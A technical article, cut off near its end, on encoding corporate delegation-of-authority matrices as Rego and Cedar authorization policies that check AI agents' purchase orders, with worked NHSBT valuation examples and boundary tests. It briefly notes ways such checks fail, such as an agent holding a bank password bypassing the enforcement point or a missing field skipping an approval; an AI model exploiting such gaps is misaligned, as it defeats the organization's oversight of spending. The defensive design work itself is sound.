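# Encoding Corporate Delegation-of-Authority Matrices as Authorization Policies for AI Agents

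## Delegation-of-authority matrices and software authorization

A delegation-of-authority matrix is a table that lists which office in an organization may approve which kind of decision, up to what limit and on what conditions. Companies, universities and public bodies keep these tables so that managers can find out whose approval they need to buy equipment, settle a lawsuit or sign a lease. Organizations are now starting to hand such work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions through software tools. An agent that can place orders can place one that nobody with the authority to approve it has approved. This raises the question of whether an organization can turn its matrix into rules that software checks before the agent acts.

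According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, organizations can increasingly describe an agent's capabilities but often have no consistent way to determine what it may do in a particular workflow, a gap that such rules would fill.

### How authority reaches an office

In a company, authority starts with the board of directors. NACD's *Delegated Authority* (2025), a guide that the law firm Sidley Austin wrote for the US National Association of Corporate Directors, explains that state law makes the board responsible for managing and directing the business. The board of any sizeable company delegates operations to the chief executive and subordinate managers. The board may rely on them as long as this is reasonable, and it must keep assessing whether it is.

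A reserved matter is a decision that the board keeps for itself, whatever the amount. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* notes that the UK Corporate Governance Code calls for a formal schedule of these matters. Mitie, a listed British company, provides an example in its *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026). Its directors keep decisions on the annual budget, the dividend policy and changes to the capital structure. They also approve the group's register of delegated authorities, which includes the chief executive's own limits, so the chief executive cannot raise those limits alone.

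Authority passes down from the top in steps and usually shrinks along the way. Under Stanford University's *Signature and Financial Approval Authority*, the trustees give the president a general power to sign agreements and approve transactions, with exceptions. The president delegates to officers, deans and directors, who may pass some of their authority to people in their own reporting line. As a rule of thumb, nobody should delegate more than half of their own financial approval authority, and the delegator remains responsible for overseeing its use. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) follows a similar pattern. The chief executive exercises any powers the board has not kept or given to a committee, and may take back powers from officers.

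### What the rows and columns contain

The University of Waterloo's *Signing Authority and Approval Policy* (2025) includes a register that is easy to read as a matrix. Each row combines a category of contract with a band of dollar amounts. The columns give the signing authority, any additional approvals and the guidelines that apply. For ordinary expenses outside research, the rows up to $200,000 come to this:

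| Amount | Who signs | Additional approval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | An approved delegate in the department | None listed |
| Over $50,000, up to $100,000 | The head of the faculty or department, and either the manager of procurement operations or the contract specialist | None listed |
| Over $100,000, up to $200,000 | The head of the faculty or department, and the director of procure-to-pay | Chief information officer, for an IT project |

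A general principle at the front of the register requires the chief information officer to approve any contract that involves an IT project. Only the last row of the table repeats this requirement, so the other rows are incomplete on their own. A gift agreement above $10 million requires three signatures from senior officers and the approval of the Board of Governors, or of its executive committee between board meetings.

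Such a table contains two kinds of number. A signing limit is the largest commitment an office-holder may approve or sign for the organization; the departmental delegate's is $50,000. An approval threshold is the value at which an additional or higher approver is required. The two are often the same figure, but at $100,000 only the procurement officer changes and the head of department still signs, so that figure is a threshold but not the head's limit.

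Thresholds are also easily confused with reserved matters, since both can send a decision to the board. At Stanford University, financial commitments above $25 million need the trustees' approval, except for ordinary running costs such as wages and utilities. This is a threshold because smaller commitments of the same kind do not go to the trustees. Mitie's dividend policy is a reserved matter, which goes to the board regardless of the amount involved.

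The same Stanford policy distinguishes two powers that people tend to confuse. Financial approval authority lets someone commit funds within their own unit, while signature authority lets someone bind the university to an agreement. Holding one does not confer the other, so a matrix with a single "approver" column would not show which authority a person has.

Most large organizations seem to have such a document. The accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance, a US association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, surveyed more than 200 of the Society's members. Nearly 90% of the companies they represented had a delegation-of-authority policy (*Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release*, 2025). In *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance*, Morrison (2025) splits this figure into 79% with a formal or written policy and 11% with an informal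 one. Just over half of the policies combined a memo with a matrix. The respondents belong to a professional body for corporate governance, so the share among all companies could well be lower.

Maintaining a delegation policy proved harder than having one, and EY identified training, enforcement and updating as the weak points. EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* reports that 40% of organizations regularly train staff on changes to the policy, while Morrison gives about 35%. Nearly half had no formal materiality policy, a rule for deciding which sums and events are large enough to matter. These gaps matter to anyone planning to encode a matrix, because software will apply an outdated limit as strictly as a current one.

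Companies already use software to check authority limits. Kelley Pruetz, a research lead at the American Productivity and Quality Center, describes a separate survey of more than 300 finance leaders. Nearly three-quarters used technology such as enterprise resource planning systems, which handle purchasing and accounts, to track how people used delegated authority. Many of the available tools can stop a transaction that falls outside the policy. But 37% of respondents reviewed their delegation policy only when a need arose.

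### How software decides what an agent may do

A purchasing system offers its users a fixed set of forms. An agent chooses its own steps, and may combine several programs to reach a goal. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the mechanism. Developers show the language model a description of each available tool. The model writes a structured request, the program that hosts the model carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which may then plan something else. That structured request is a tool call. One for buying furniture might look like this:

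```
create_purchase_order(
    supplier    = "Northfield Furniture",
    item        = "laboratory benches",
    amount      = 72000,
    currency    = "CAD",
    cost_centre = "Faculty of Science"
)
```

Surapani and colleagues argue for checking authority when an agent requests an action. The requester, the action and its details are all known at that point, whereas a broad credential issued when the agent starts up covers whatever the agent later does.

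The check has to cover authorization (whether a party may take a particular action) as well as authentication (who is making the request). An agent can be authenticated without being authorized. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that an agent can produce a valid signature after its sponsor has lost the authority behind it, or on a payment that differs from the one a person approved.

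Programmers have two standard ways to express who may do what. In role-based access control (RBAC), permissions attach to roles, and people or agents get them by holding a role. For example, everyone with the role "department buyer" may create purchase orders, and a buyer who moves to another job loses that permission along with the role. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), permission depends on attributes of the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a buyer may create a purchase order if the amount is at most $50,000, the cost centre belongs to the buyer's own department and the supplier is on the approved list. Encoding a matrix requires elements of both, since its offices work like roles while its bands and conditions depend on attributes.

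Policy-as-code means writing such rules in a formal language, then versioning and testing them like any other software. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, includes a sample policy for a banking agent. Its "send money" block permits transfers from a bank account only if the agent's purpose is to pay a bill or send a payment, its trust score is at least 0.8, and it has already looked up the balance. The permission lapses after 30 seconds. The block does not specify which office must approve a larger payment, which a delegation-of-authority matrix would do.

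Authorization rules take effect only when software evaluates and enforces them. A decision point is the program that evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and an enforcement point is the program that blocks an action unless the decision point permits it. Bucci and Lu write in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that a common source of governance failure is the assumption that a system configured with rules will enforce them everywhere.

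### The proposal

Before each consequential tool call, the enforcement point sends the call and the relevant facts to the decision point. The decision point applies rules derived from the matrix and returns a permit, a denial, or a list of the offices that must approve the call.

Suppose the agent that wrote the purchase order above works for a departmental delegate under the Waterloo rules. The $72,000 order exceeds the delegate's limit, so the decision point returns "approval needed" and names as approvers the head of the faculty and either the manager of procurement operations or the contract specialist. For a $30,000 order, it returns "permit", provided the delegate has given the agent that power. For a call to open a bank account, it returns "deny" if the university has given the agent no role in banking.

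The World Economic Forum defines "consequential" outputs as those with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational impact, or a significant effect on customers. Looking up a supplier's price list would rarely qualify, but it may still need an ordinary access check, because Surapani and colleagues treat even low-risk reads as subject to authorization.

Several recent designs come near to this. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) starts from the observation that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of approving every action. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions *a* for which four conditions all hold:

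D = { a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

The four conditions are semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. A matrix would mainly fill in the procedural and institutional conditions. It would help much less in determining what an instruction means or whether the evidence is sound. Joint signatures also have a counterpart in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), where a group delegation takes effect only if a set number of people authorize it.

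The closest match is the system that Blackburn and colleagues describe for their company, ChainIT. It keeps a versioned record of who holds which authority, for what purpose and within what limits. An agent can act alone within its granted limits, but a new payee or a higher value requires approval from a person with independent authority for that exact transaction. This is a vendor's account of its own architecture, so it is weak evidence that the system works in a real finance department.

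All of this depends on authority belonging to an office rather than to whoever gives the order. At Stanford University, only authorized staff in the treasurer's office may open a bank account, and in general only the Office of Development may accept gifts. A dean has neither power, even with a large spending limit, so an agent should refuse a dean's order to open an account. Authority also ends when a person leaves the job, so a former finance chief whose login still works has no signing authority. As Bucci and Lu put it, an automated system can exercise only the authority that somebody who holds it has granted. A check therefore needs to establish which office a call is made for and whether that office holds the power in question, however senior or insistent the person sounds.

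### Three separate questions

Whether the proposal would work is really three questions, and a good answer to one does not help with the others.

A delegation-of-authority matrix is likely to contain some clauses that can be written as formal rules and others that cannot. Dollar bands and job titles are fairly easy to formalize. But Stanford University also expects its delegates to exercise "sound business judgment" and to consult colleagues whose responsibilities overlap with theirs, and software cannot check either requirement by comparing two numbers. Bucci and Lu note that turning an organization's written policy into operational rules always takes interpretation.

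Even perfect rules cannot stop an unauthorized payment if the agent also holds a password for the bank's payment site, because the agent can then pay a supplier without passing the enforcement point. The enforcement point also needs a default for when the decision point goes offline. Bucci and Lu recommend refusal whenever the system cannot confirm that an action is authorized.

Even a correct, properly enforced rule gives the wrong result if the decision point receives the wrong figures. Stanford counts a financial commitment as the total the university will have to pay over the full term of an agreement, so a five-year contract at $6 million a year is a $30 million commitment and, unless an exemption applies, goes to the trustees. If an agent enters the annual price in the amount field, the system will treat the contract as a $6 million commitment and won't send it to the trustees.

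## Reading a matrix and sorting its clauses

Anyone writing rules from a matrix must first work out what each cell requires and which records would show whether that requirement has been met. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs blood donation in England and organ donation across the UK, has a scheme of delegation that is useful for practice. Its ten-page table of financial limits covers items from petty cash to projects worth more than £150 million.

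Anyone can read the scheme because NHSBT is a public body. Its chief executive answers to Parliament for its spending, and its board considers changes to the scheme at public meetings. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHSBT DHSC Framework Agreement* follows the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, so the decisions in many rows of the table also need approval from outside the organization.

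Private companies have less reason to publish their limits. The *Authority Delegations Policy* (2023) of Service Stream, an Australian contractor, sets out the principles but mentions the "Authority Delegation Matrix" only in a list of related documents. The Post Office, a British company, publishes its matrix, but its sole shareholder is a government department, according to its *The Role of the Board*, so it is not a typical company.

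### Which text to encode

NHSBT reviews its scheme every year, so the first step is to find the right edition. The company secretary and an assistant director of finance asked the board to approve a draft revision on 18 May 2026 (Dominy and Boud, 2026, *Standing Orders, Scheme of Delegation and Standing Financial Instructions*). The figures below come from the April 2025 edition unless attributed to the draft.

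Who makes a decision can depend on which edition of the table is used. In the April 2025 table, a £12 million supplier contract needs the board's endorsement and then the department's approval. The draft table, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of Financial Delegated Limits*, raises that threshold from £10 million to £20 million, which leaves the same contract within the chief executive's limit. The draft shows its revisions as tracked changes. In plain text the old and new thresholds run together as "£10m£20m", so a program that extracts numbers from the file could pick up either one.

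The table also depends on other documents. It shows only what the scheme calls the "first level" of delegation, and each director is responsible for delegating further down. Several rows refer to separate guidance on the finance department's intranet. Anyone encoding the table also needs those documents, or the rules will cover only directors, even for decisions that more junior managers make every day.

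Job titles need the same care. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Standing Financial Instructions* (2026), a draft of the companion rulebook, defines an "Executive Director" as an officer who sits on the board, but the next entry includes directors who do not. Many purchases need an executive director's approval, so the choice of definition changes who can approve them. The rulebook requires staff who are unsure how to interpret it to seek the chief financial officer's advice before acting, and a programmer should do the same before picking a definition.

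### What the columns and verbs mean

The NHSBT table has columns for outside bodies, the board, the chief executive and other officers. An earlier column, headed "Director responsible for compliance", names the chief financial officer in most rows, but it does not show who approves a request. In the property row, for example, the chief financial officer is responsible for compliance, but the department's property team gives the approval. A program that treated every office in that row as an approver would wrongly send the request to the chief financial officer.

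The verbs also matter, because the table distinguishes approval from endorsement. Some cells contain only "oversight" or "in consultation with the Board", with no explanation of what either would involve for a particular transaction.

Post Office's *Delegated Authorities* (2024) is tidier in this respect. It opens with a key to four terms:

- "Approve" is the final authorization of a decision.
- "Approve for recommendation" allows a request to go on to the next stage.
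- "Consent" is permission to proceed with a decision that the company has authorized.
- "Approve subject to Shareholder consent" takes effect only when the shareholder has consented.

Post Office's *Delegated Authorities Matrix* (2025) leaves the key unchanged. A programmer could turn each term in the key into a status that a request holds until the next body acts.

The Post Office matrix is less helpful than the NHSBT table for everyday purchases. Its columns are mostly committees, and operating expenditure above £5 million goes to the board. Below that, the chief executive may approve spending or delegate the power, but the matrix does not name the delegates, so a manager with a £600,000 purchase could not find the right approver from this document alone. The NHSBT table lists approvers down to assistant directors and, for some write-offs, an individual accountant.

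### Eight kinds of clause

A sensible way to sort the clauses is by the information a rule would need to apply them. The NHSBT scheme contains at least eight kinds of clause.

| Kind of clause | Example from the scheme | What the software has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain limit | The chief financial officer may approve a staff loan of up to £10,000 | The amount, and who holds the office |
| Joint approval | Two assistant directors, one from finance and one from human resources, jointly write off a salary overpayment of up to £3,000 | Both approvals |
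| Endorsement before approval | The Investment Committee endorses a project above £3 million before the chief executive approves it | Which approvals exist and when each was given |
| Condition on other data | The delegation is zero if existing budgets do not contain the spending | The budget and what remains of it |
| Valuation rule | A purchase counts at its whole-life cost | Contract length, asset life and tax |
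| History rule | An agency worker rehired within three months counts as continuous | Earlier placements |
| Absence rule | An absent officer's superior exercises that officer's powers | Leave records, reporting lines and temporary delegations |
| Judgment | Officers should not use their powers where they think public concern is likely | A person's assessment |

Even a plain limit may apply to something other than money. A director may add permanent staff up to 2% of the directorate's established posts or five posts, whichever is lower, if the directorate's existing budget can fund them on a recurring basis. The limit is two posts in a directorate of 100 and reaches its maximum of five in a directorate of 250. The decision point therefore needs the number of established posts from the personnel system as well as the number of new posts in the request.

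The table usually shows joint approvals with the word "plus", and each approval can have its own value limits. A supplier contract of up to £3 million needs approval from both an executive director and a commercial officer. The commercial officer is the Head of Commercial up to £250,000, the Assistant Director Commercial up to £1 million and the Commercial Director up to £3 million. The table does not specify whether one person may give both approvals, which could happen when a manager stands in for an absent colleague.

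An endorsement must come before the approval it supports. If the chief executive approves a £4 million project on Monday and the Investment Committee endorses it on Thursday, both names are on the file, but the process has breached the scheme. A rule that only counts approvals would not detect the breach. Business cases for the largest projects also go to the department's investment bodies, but only after NHSBT has completed its internal steps.

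Under the budget condition, an executive director with a £500,000 project limit cannot approve even £5,000 of spending outside the budget, and the request goes to the Investment Committee. The 2026 draft appears to drop the note setting this condition, since it renumbers the notes that follow. But another part of the scheme still limits budget holders to their approved annual budget, and Dominy and Boud list no change to that part. The software would need a connection to the accounts in either case.

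Some conditions depend on a list instead of a balance. At the Post Office, one committee may approve up to £5 million of spending on change projects, but only for initiatives in a quarterly investment plan. To apply this limit, the software would need the amount, the committee's name, the current plan, and a reliable way to match a purchase to an entry in the plan.

History rules depend on facts that an ordinary request leaves out. An agent booking a temporary worker would probably send a name, a daily rate and two dates. If the worker finished another placement six weeks earlier, NHSBT treats the new placement as a continuation that needs the department's approval. To detect this, the software must search past placements and recognize the same person even if a different agency supplied the worker. The draft limits the rule to workers rehired "in the same role", so each placement record would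 also need a reliable description of the role.

Under the scheme, an absent officer's powers pass to their superior unless NHSBT has formally delegated them to someone else temporarily and notified the chief financial officer. The scheme does not specify whether an afternoon of meetings counts as absence. The companion rulebook adds that a job title includes anyone with proper authority to represent the office-holder, so the software needs a register of these stand-ins. It should also record any powers the chief executive has taken back.

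Similar clauses appear elsewhere in the health service, but their details vary. The contents page of Queen Victoria Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Reservation of Powers and Scheme of Delegation* (2025) lists sections on absence and on caution in using delegated powers. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Scheme of Delegation* (2024) also passes powers to an absent officer's superior, but requires the board to approve any alternative. Whoever stands in for the chief executive must take advice from the chief financial officer before using the chief executive's powers. A single ready-made absence rule would therefore not fit both organizations.

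Some clauses require a person's judgment, which can change a numerical limit. NHSBT's chief executive may approve certain compensation payments of up to £95,000. If a payment is "novel, contentious or repercussive", the limit falls to zero, and the department and the Treasury must approve the payment in advance. At the Post Office, a footnote on loans and guarantees also requires a case-by-case decision on whether an arrangement is in the ordinary course of business.

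Organizations can make such clauses easier to encode by recording the judgment separately. The NHSBT draft requires the chief financial officer to endorse "high risk" sales contracts. It lists signs of high risk, such as uncapped liability or the transfer of intellectual property, but the legal team assigns the rating in a risk assessment. Software could then check for the rating without judging the contract.

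### Putting a value on the request

Most mistakes in applying a money limit will probably come from calculating the amount, because the scheme measures it in several ways. For projects and supplier contracts, the cost must cover the life of the asset or the length of the contract, whichever is longer. Equipment with a ten-year life on a three-year contract therefore counts at ten years' cost. Where there is no clear alternative, the calculation "may default to five years".

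Under the draft, the value of a supplier contract includes any options to extend it. A two-year contract with three optional years would count as five years, even if nobody expects to use the options. An agent that reads only the initial term from the supplier's quotation would enter less than half of the value if the annual price stays the same.

VAT, the UK's sales tax, complicates the comparison further. Most of NHSBT's internal limits on projects and purchases exclude VAT, while its limits on asset sales and losses include it. At the standard rate of 20%, a £220,000 supplier contract costs £264,000 with VAT. The correct commercial approver is the Head of Commercial, whose limit is £250,000 without VAT. If the agent submits the larger figure, the request goes to the Assistant Director Commercial instead, which only slows the approval. But leaving VAT out of an asset sale or loss could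 send the decision to someone without the authority to make it.

One row can set limits both with and without VAT. The board approves ordinary projects that cost more than £10 million excluding VAT and less than £50 million including VAT. A project that costs £42 million before VAT costs £50.4 million with it, so the board can only endorse the project before sending it to the department. A single field called "amount" is therefore not enough, and the request needs either two clearly labelled amounts or one labelled amount and a reliable tax calculation.

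In the rules for agency workers, a small difference in wording can change who approves a placement. A placement of less than six months at £400 a day, plus a £30 agency fee, costs £516 a day with 20% VAT on the total. Under the April 2025 scheme, placements costing £500 or more a day, including the fee and VAT, go to the chief executive, an approval panel in the department and a minister. The draft includes the fee but excludes VAT, so the relevant figure is £430 and the chief financial officer and an internal panel can approve the placement.

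To value a purchase, the software may also have to split it by type of spending. Where a project combines running costs, capital and IT, NHSBT applies the lowest relevant threshold. Ordinary projects need the department's approval at £50 million and IT projects at £25 million, so including some IT in a £30 million project adds an outside approval. The agent must therefore report what the money buys as well as the total.

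### A software subscription worked by hand

Suppose an NHSBT manager asks an agent to buy software that costs £120,000 a year before VAT, with no fixed end date. The money is in the budget. There is no contract length to use and no clear alternative, so the five-year default applies:

£120,000 × 5 = £600,000

VAT would bring this to £720,000, but the internal limits here exclude VAT. The next step is to classify the purchase as an ordinary supplier contract or a project. NHSBT defines projects and programmes as any temporary team and use of resources to deliver change. Introducing a new system, with a team to install it and retrain people, looks like a project under that definition, while renewing a subscription that staff already use looks like an ordinary supplier contract.

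As a supplier contract, the purchase needs an executive director plus the Assistant Director Commercial. It also needs the chief digital and information officer (CDIO), because the contract contains IT spending. Someone preparing the matrix might write the clause out like this before turning it into code:

```
category     external spend with suppliers
measure      whole-life cost, excluding VAT
range        above £250,000, up to £1,000,000
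approvers    Executive Director
             + Assistant Director Commercial
             + CDIO, if the contract contains IT spending
look up      contract length, asset life, IT content,
             budget, current office-holders
origin       Scheme of Delegation, April 2025, section 10
```

Treated as a project, the same £600,000 goes to the Investment Committee, which handles projects above £500,000 and up to £3 million. The CDIO must approve the IT spending, and the commercial team must approve the use of an outside supplier, though the project rule does not specify which commercial officer does so. The scale for supplier contracts suggests the Assistant Director Commercial, but NHSBT would need to confirm that inference.

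A note beside these limits also requires IT purchases to comply with the table's separate rows for digital and technology spending. Under those rows, technology spending above £100,000 and digital spending of any amount must go to the department's Digital and Technology Assurance Team. The table does not define the difference between digital and technology spending, but this purchase needs the department's approval under both rows.

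A separate row authorizes commercial staff to sign the contract after approval, provided nothing material has changed since the full business case was approved. The Assistant Director Commercial signs a contract worth £600,000. Under the draft, the Head of Commercial could sign it, because their signing limit rises from £500,000 to £1.5 million.

At Stanford University, the power to sign does not replace the other approvals. Similarly, the University of Rhode Island's *Table of Delegations* (2026) keeps every review and approval requirement in force when signatories delegate their power.

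Suppose the agent reads the first year's price, £120,000, from the quotation and submits it as the value. The comparison below uses the April 2025 limits.

| Step | Correct value, £600,000 | First year only, £120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval as a supplier contract | Executive Director, Assistant Director Commercial and CDIO | Executive Director, Head of Commercial and CDIO |
| Approval as a project | Investment Committee, CDIO and commercial team | Director (Band 9), CDIO and commercial team |
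| Outside approval | Department's Digital and Technology Assurance Team | The same team |
| Signature | Assistant Director Commercial | Senior Commercial Lead |

The damage depends on the kind of purchase. For a supplier contract, a less senior commercial officer takes part, but the same executive director and CDIO still see the request. For a project, one director takes a decision that belongs to a committee. The director would be acting within the limit shown on screen and might have no reason to suspect an error.

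Who must approve a project depends on the length of the subscription as well as its price. At £120,000 a year, a project goes to a director if it lasts one or two years, to an executive director if it lasts three or four, and to the Investment Committee if it lasts five. A manager who tells the agent that the software will "probably" be replaced after four years lowers the value to £480,000 and avoids the committee. The scheme does not specify who decides whether that counts as a clear alternative to five years, so the rule should take the end date from a contract or an approved plan, not from the person making the request.

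This purchase would go to the department's team at either value, since even the first year's price exceeds £100,000. The approver is less clear for software at £90,000 a year. It would cost £450,000 over five years, but the whole-life rule appears beside the limits for projects and supplier contracts, and the technology row has no valuation rule of its own. If the row's limit applies to whole-life cost, the department must approve the purchase, but if it applies to annual cost, the CDIO can approve it under that row without the department. NHSBT's finance team would have to settle this before anyone could encode the row.

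## Writing the matrix as rules and testing them

Once the finance team has decided what a row means, a programmer can turn it into code. Most business software already has roles, so the obvious first attempt is to create one for each kind of approver.

### Why roles alone fail

A role is a fixed label that does not depend on the amount in a request. If the software can check only roles, the label must include the band, as in "executive director, supplier contracts, £250,000 to £1 million".

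The number of roles grows quickly. In NHS Blood and Transplant's table, the limits for supplier contracts have four bands up to £10 million. Three offices can take part in each band, counting the CDIO for IT spending, so this row needs 12 roles. The project limits have five bands up to £10 million and need 16 roles, which brings the total to 28 for just two sets of limits in a table with more than 30 rows. An executive director's powers cover only their own directorate, so with ten directorates, the four executive-director roles become 40 and the total rises to 64.

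A designer could merge some of these, because the executive director's part is the same in three of the bands. But the software would still have to compare the amount with a limit to determine which role to look for, and that comparison is already an attribute rule.

The rules are simpler if the office is a role and the amount, category, directorate and IT content are attributes. When a threshold changes, as the board's does in the 2026 draft, an attribute rule needs only a new number. With roles alone, someone has to rename the roles and check who holds each one.

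### The decision as a formula

Each rule *i* has a condition and a set of offices Aᵢ. If a request *r* meets the condition, the rule adds those offices to the ones that must approve *r*. V(r) is the set of valid approvals already on file for *r*.

```
M(r)        =  the rules whose conditions r meets
Required(r) =  the union of Aᵢ for every rule i in M(r)

Permit r  if and only if  M(r) ≠ ∅  and  Required(r) ⊆ V(r)
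```

If no rule matches, the answer is "deny", regardless of who has approved the request. If at least one rule matches but approvals are missing, the request still needs approval from the offices in Required(r) that are not in V(r).

If the £600,000 software subscription from the previous section is treated as a supplier contract, it needs four approvals. The general rule for these contracts requires an executive director, the rule for the £250,000 to £1 million band adds the Assistant Director Commercial, and the IT rules add the CDIO and the health department's Digital and Technology Assurance Team. If only the executive director and the CDIO have approved, the other two approvals are missing.

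An approval belongs in V(r) only if the current office-holder gave it for this exact request and in the right order, so an approval given before a required endorsement does not count.

Some clauses don't fit a plain list of required offices. For some contracts, the University of Waterloo accepts approval from either of two procurement officers. A rule can express this by requiring one "procurement approval" that either officer may give.

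Clauses that add an approver to an existing list are riskier. Suppose a programmer writes "IT spending needs the CDIO" as a rule with no upper limit, and the encoding has no other rule for contracts above £3 million. Only the CDIO rule would then match a £12 million IT contract, so the CDIO's approval alone would release the money. An added requirement must never count as a match by itself.

### The example in Rego

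Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source decision point. This file covers supplier contracts of up to £3 million that are within budget:

```rego
package nhsbt.supplier_contracts

default allow := false

in_scope if {
    input.category == "supplier_contract"
    input.in_budget == true
    is_boolean(input.contains_it)
    input.value_ex_vat > 0
    input.value_ex_vat <= 3000000
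}

required contains "executive_director" if in_scope

required contains "head_of_commercial" if {
    in_scope
    input.value_ex_vat <= 250000
}

required contains "assistant_director_commercial" if {
    in_scope
    input.value_ex_vat > 250000
    input.value_ex_vat <= 1000000
}

required contains "commercial_director" if {
    in_scope
    input.value_ex_vat > 1000000
}

required contains office if {
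    in_scope
    input.contains_it
    some office in {"cdio", "dhsc_digital_team"}
}

missing := required - {office | some office in input.approvals}

allow if {
    in_scope
    count(missing) == 0
}
```

The `package` line gives the file a name that other software can query. The `default` line makes the answer `false` unless another rule makes it `true`. `input` is the request, including the approvals on file.

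Every line inside a pair of braces must hold for the rule to apply. The `in_scope` rule checks the category, the budget and the range of values. Its `is_boolean` line requires the request to include a true-or-false field for whether the contract contains IT spending. Without that line, a request that left the field out would skip the CDIO's approval.

Each `required contains` rule adds offices to the set if its conditions hold. All of them include `in_scope`, so none can match outside the range. Within the range, the first rule always adds the executive director, and the next three add the commercial officer for the band. The last of these rules uses `some office in` to add both offices listed for IT spending.

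The `missing` line subtracts the approvals on file from the required set. The final rule permits the order if the request is in scope and nothing is missing. For the £600,000 subscription, with approvals from the executive director and the CDIO, the two results that matter are:

```json
{
  "allow": false,
  "missing": ["assistant_director_commercial", "dhsc_digital_team"]
}
```

For a £5 million contract, `allow` is false and `missing` is empty, because no rule in the file covers it. The enforcement point must not treat an empty `missing` list as permission.

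NHSBT would also need to confirm two interpretations in the code. The code accepts only the commercial officer listed for the band, so a Commercial Director could not approve a £100,000 contract in place of the Head of Commercial. It also sends all IT spending to the department's team, although the table is less strict for technology purchases of £100,000 or less.

### The example in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source authorization language from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its rules either permit or forbid an action. As AWS explains in its documentation, Cedar denies a request if no rule matches, and a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". The middle band looks like this:

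```cedar
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"create_purchase_order",
    resource
)
when {
    context.category == "supplier_contract" &&
    context.in_budget &&
    context.value_ex_vat > 250000 &&
    context.value_ex_vat <= 1000000 &&
    context.approvals.containsAll([
        "executive_director",
        "assistant_director_commercial"
    ])
};

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"create_purchase_order",
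    resource
)
unless {
    (context has contains_it && !context.contains_it) ||
    context.approvals.containsAll(["cdio", "dhsc_digital_team"])
};
```

Each rule starts with the party making the request, the action and the thing it affects. This rule doesn't restrict `principal` or `resource`, so it applies to any agent and any order. The `when` block lists the conditions, joined by `&&` ("and"). `context` holds the facts about the request, and `containsAll` checks that both approvals are on file. The other two bands each need their own `permit` rule, with different numbers and a different commercial officer.

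The "forbid" rule blocks every purchase order unless both IT approvals are on file or the request states that it contains no IT spending. A "forbid" cannot grant anything, so the CDIO's approval alone cannot release a contract. The rule uses `has` to check that the `contains_it` field is present before reading it. Without that check, a request that omitted the field would cause an error, and Cedar ignores rules that fail with an error, so the request would not be blocked.

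For this task, the important difference between Rego and Cedar is what they return. Rego can return any data the rules compute, including the list of missing approvers. Cedar returns "allow" or "deny", so an application that uses it has to work out whom to ask, collect the approvals and submit them as input.

Cedar also reports the identifiers of the rules that decided the result, which allows a partial workaround. If the programmer writes each required approval as its own "forbid" rule, with a name such as `needs_cdio`, the application can read the missing approvers from those names.

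The order of steps is harder to express, because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. The application can check that the committee endorsed a project before the chief executive approved it, and pass the result to Cedar. AWS has a newer language, Dogwood, that handles sequences of actions, but according to InfoQ (2026), rules that use this feature can't be formally analyzed the way Cedar rules can.

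### Testing the boundaries

Most errors in a banded table are likely to be at the edges, where one wrong symbol changes the approver. These tests of the Rego file assume a contract within budget, with no IT content and with the executive director's approval on file:

| Value excluding VAT | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| £250,000 | Head of Commercial missing |
| £250,001 | Assistant Director Commercial missing |
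| £1,000,000 | Assistant Director Commercial missing |
| £1,000,001 | Commercial Director missing |
| £3,000,000 | Commercial Director missing |
| £3,000,001 | Denied, with no approver listed |

A program that rounds to whole pounds before choosing a band will put a £250,000.40 contract in the lowest band instead of the second. Storing amounts in pence avoids this error and suits Cedar, whose ordinary number type holds only whole numbers.

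Both Rego and Cedar have tools for running such tests. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) check Rego files with `opa check`, which finds code that will not compile, and `opa test`, which compares the policy's answers with the expected ones. Cedar's command-line tool accepts a file of test requests. Its code on the documentation site docs.rs shows that each test can specify the decision, the rules that should contribute to it and the number of rules that should fail with an error. Setting that number to zero would expose the missing-field problem.

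A test that expects a refusal can pass for the wrong reason. If a test request has the wrong category and also lacks a required approval, the policy will refuse it even if the approval rule is broken. A better approach is to start with a request that should succeed and change one fact at a time.

### Replaying past decisions

An organization can also run old requests through the new rules and compare the results with what its officers decided. Each disagreement needs an explanation. The rule may be wrong, the officers may have breached the scheme, or a different edition may have been in force. This test is much better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose, because old records contain many completed purchases, but few organizations keep a good record of requests that were refused or never made.

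Replay results can be hard to interpret. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, then replayed recorded agent runs through the rules. In one set of 300 runs on ordinary tasks, 89 contained an attempt to change a record, and the rules blocked all 89. Two of the rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing.

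Such a high refusal rate could mean that the agents kept breaking the policy, or that the rules made the job impossible. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether an agent could still finish its tasks, though Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way. For a purchasing system, someone would have to check which refusals were correct before the rate could be interpreted.

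After replay, the rules can run beside the live system for a while. AWS's agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, has a mode that records each decision without enforcing it, so staff can see which orders the rules would have stopped.

### Gaps and overlaps in the scheme itself

Careful encoding can reproduce a mistake in the matrix. The April 2025 scheme contains several at the edges of its bands:

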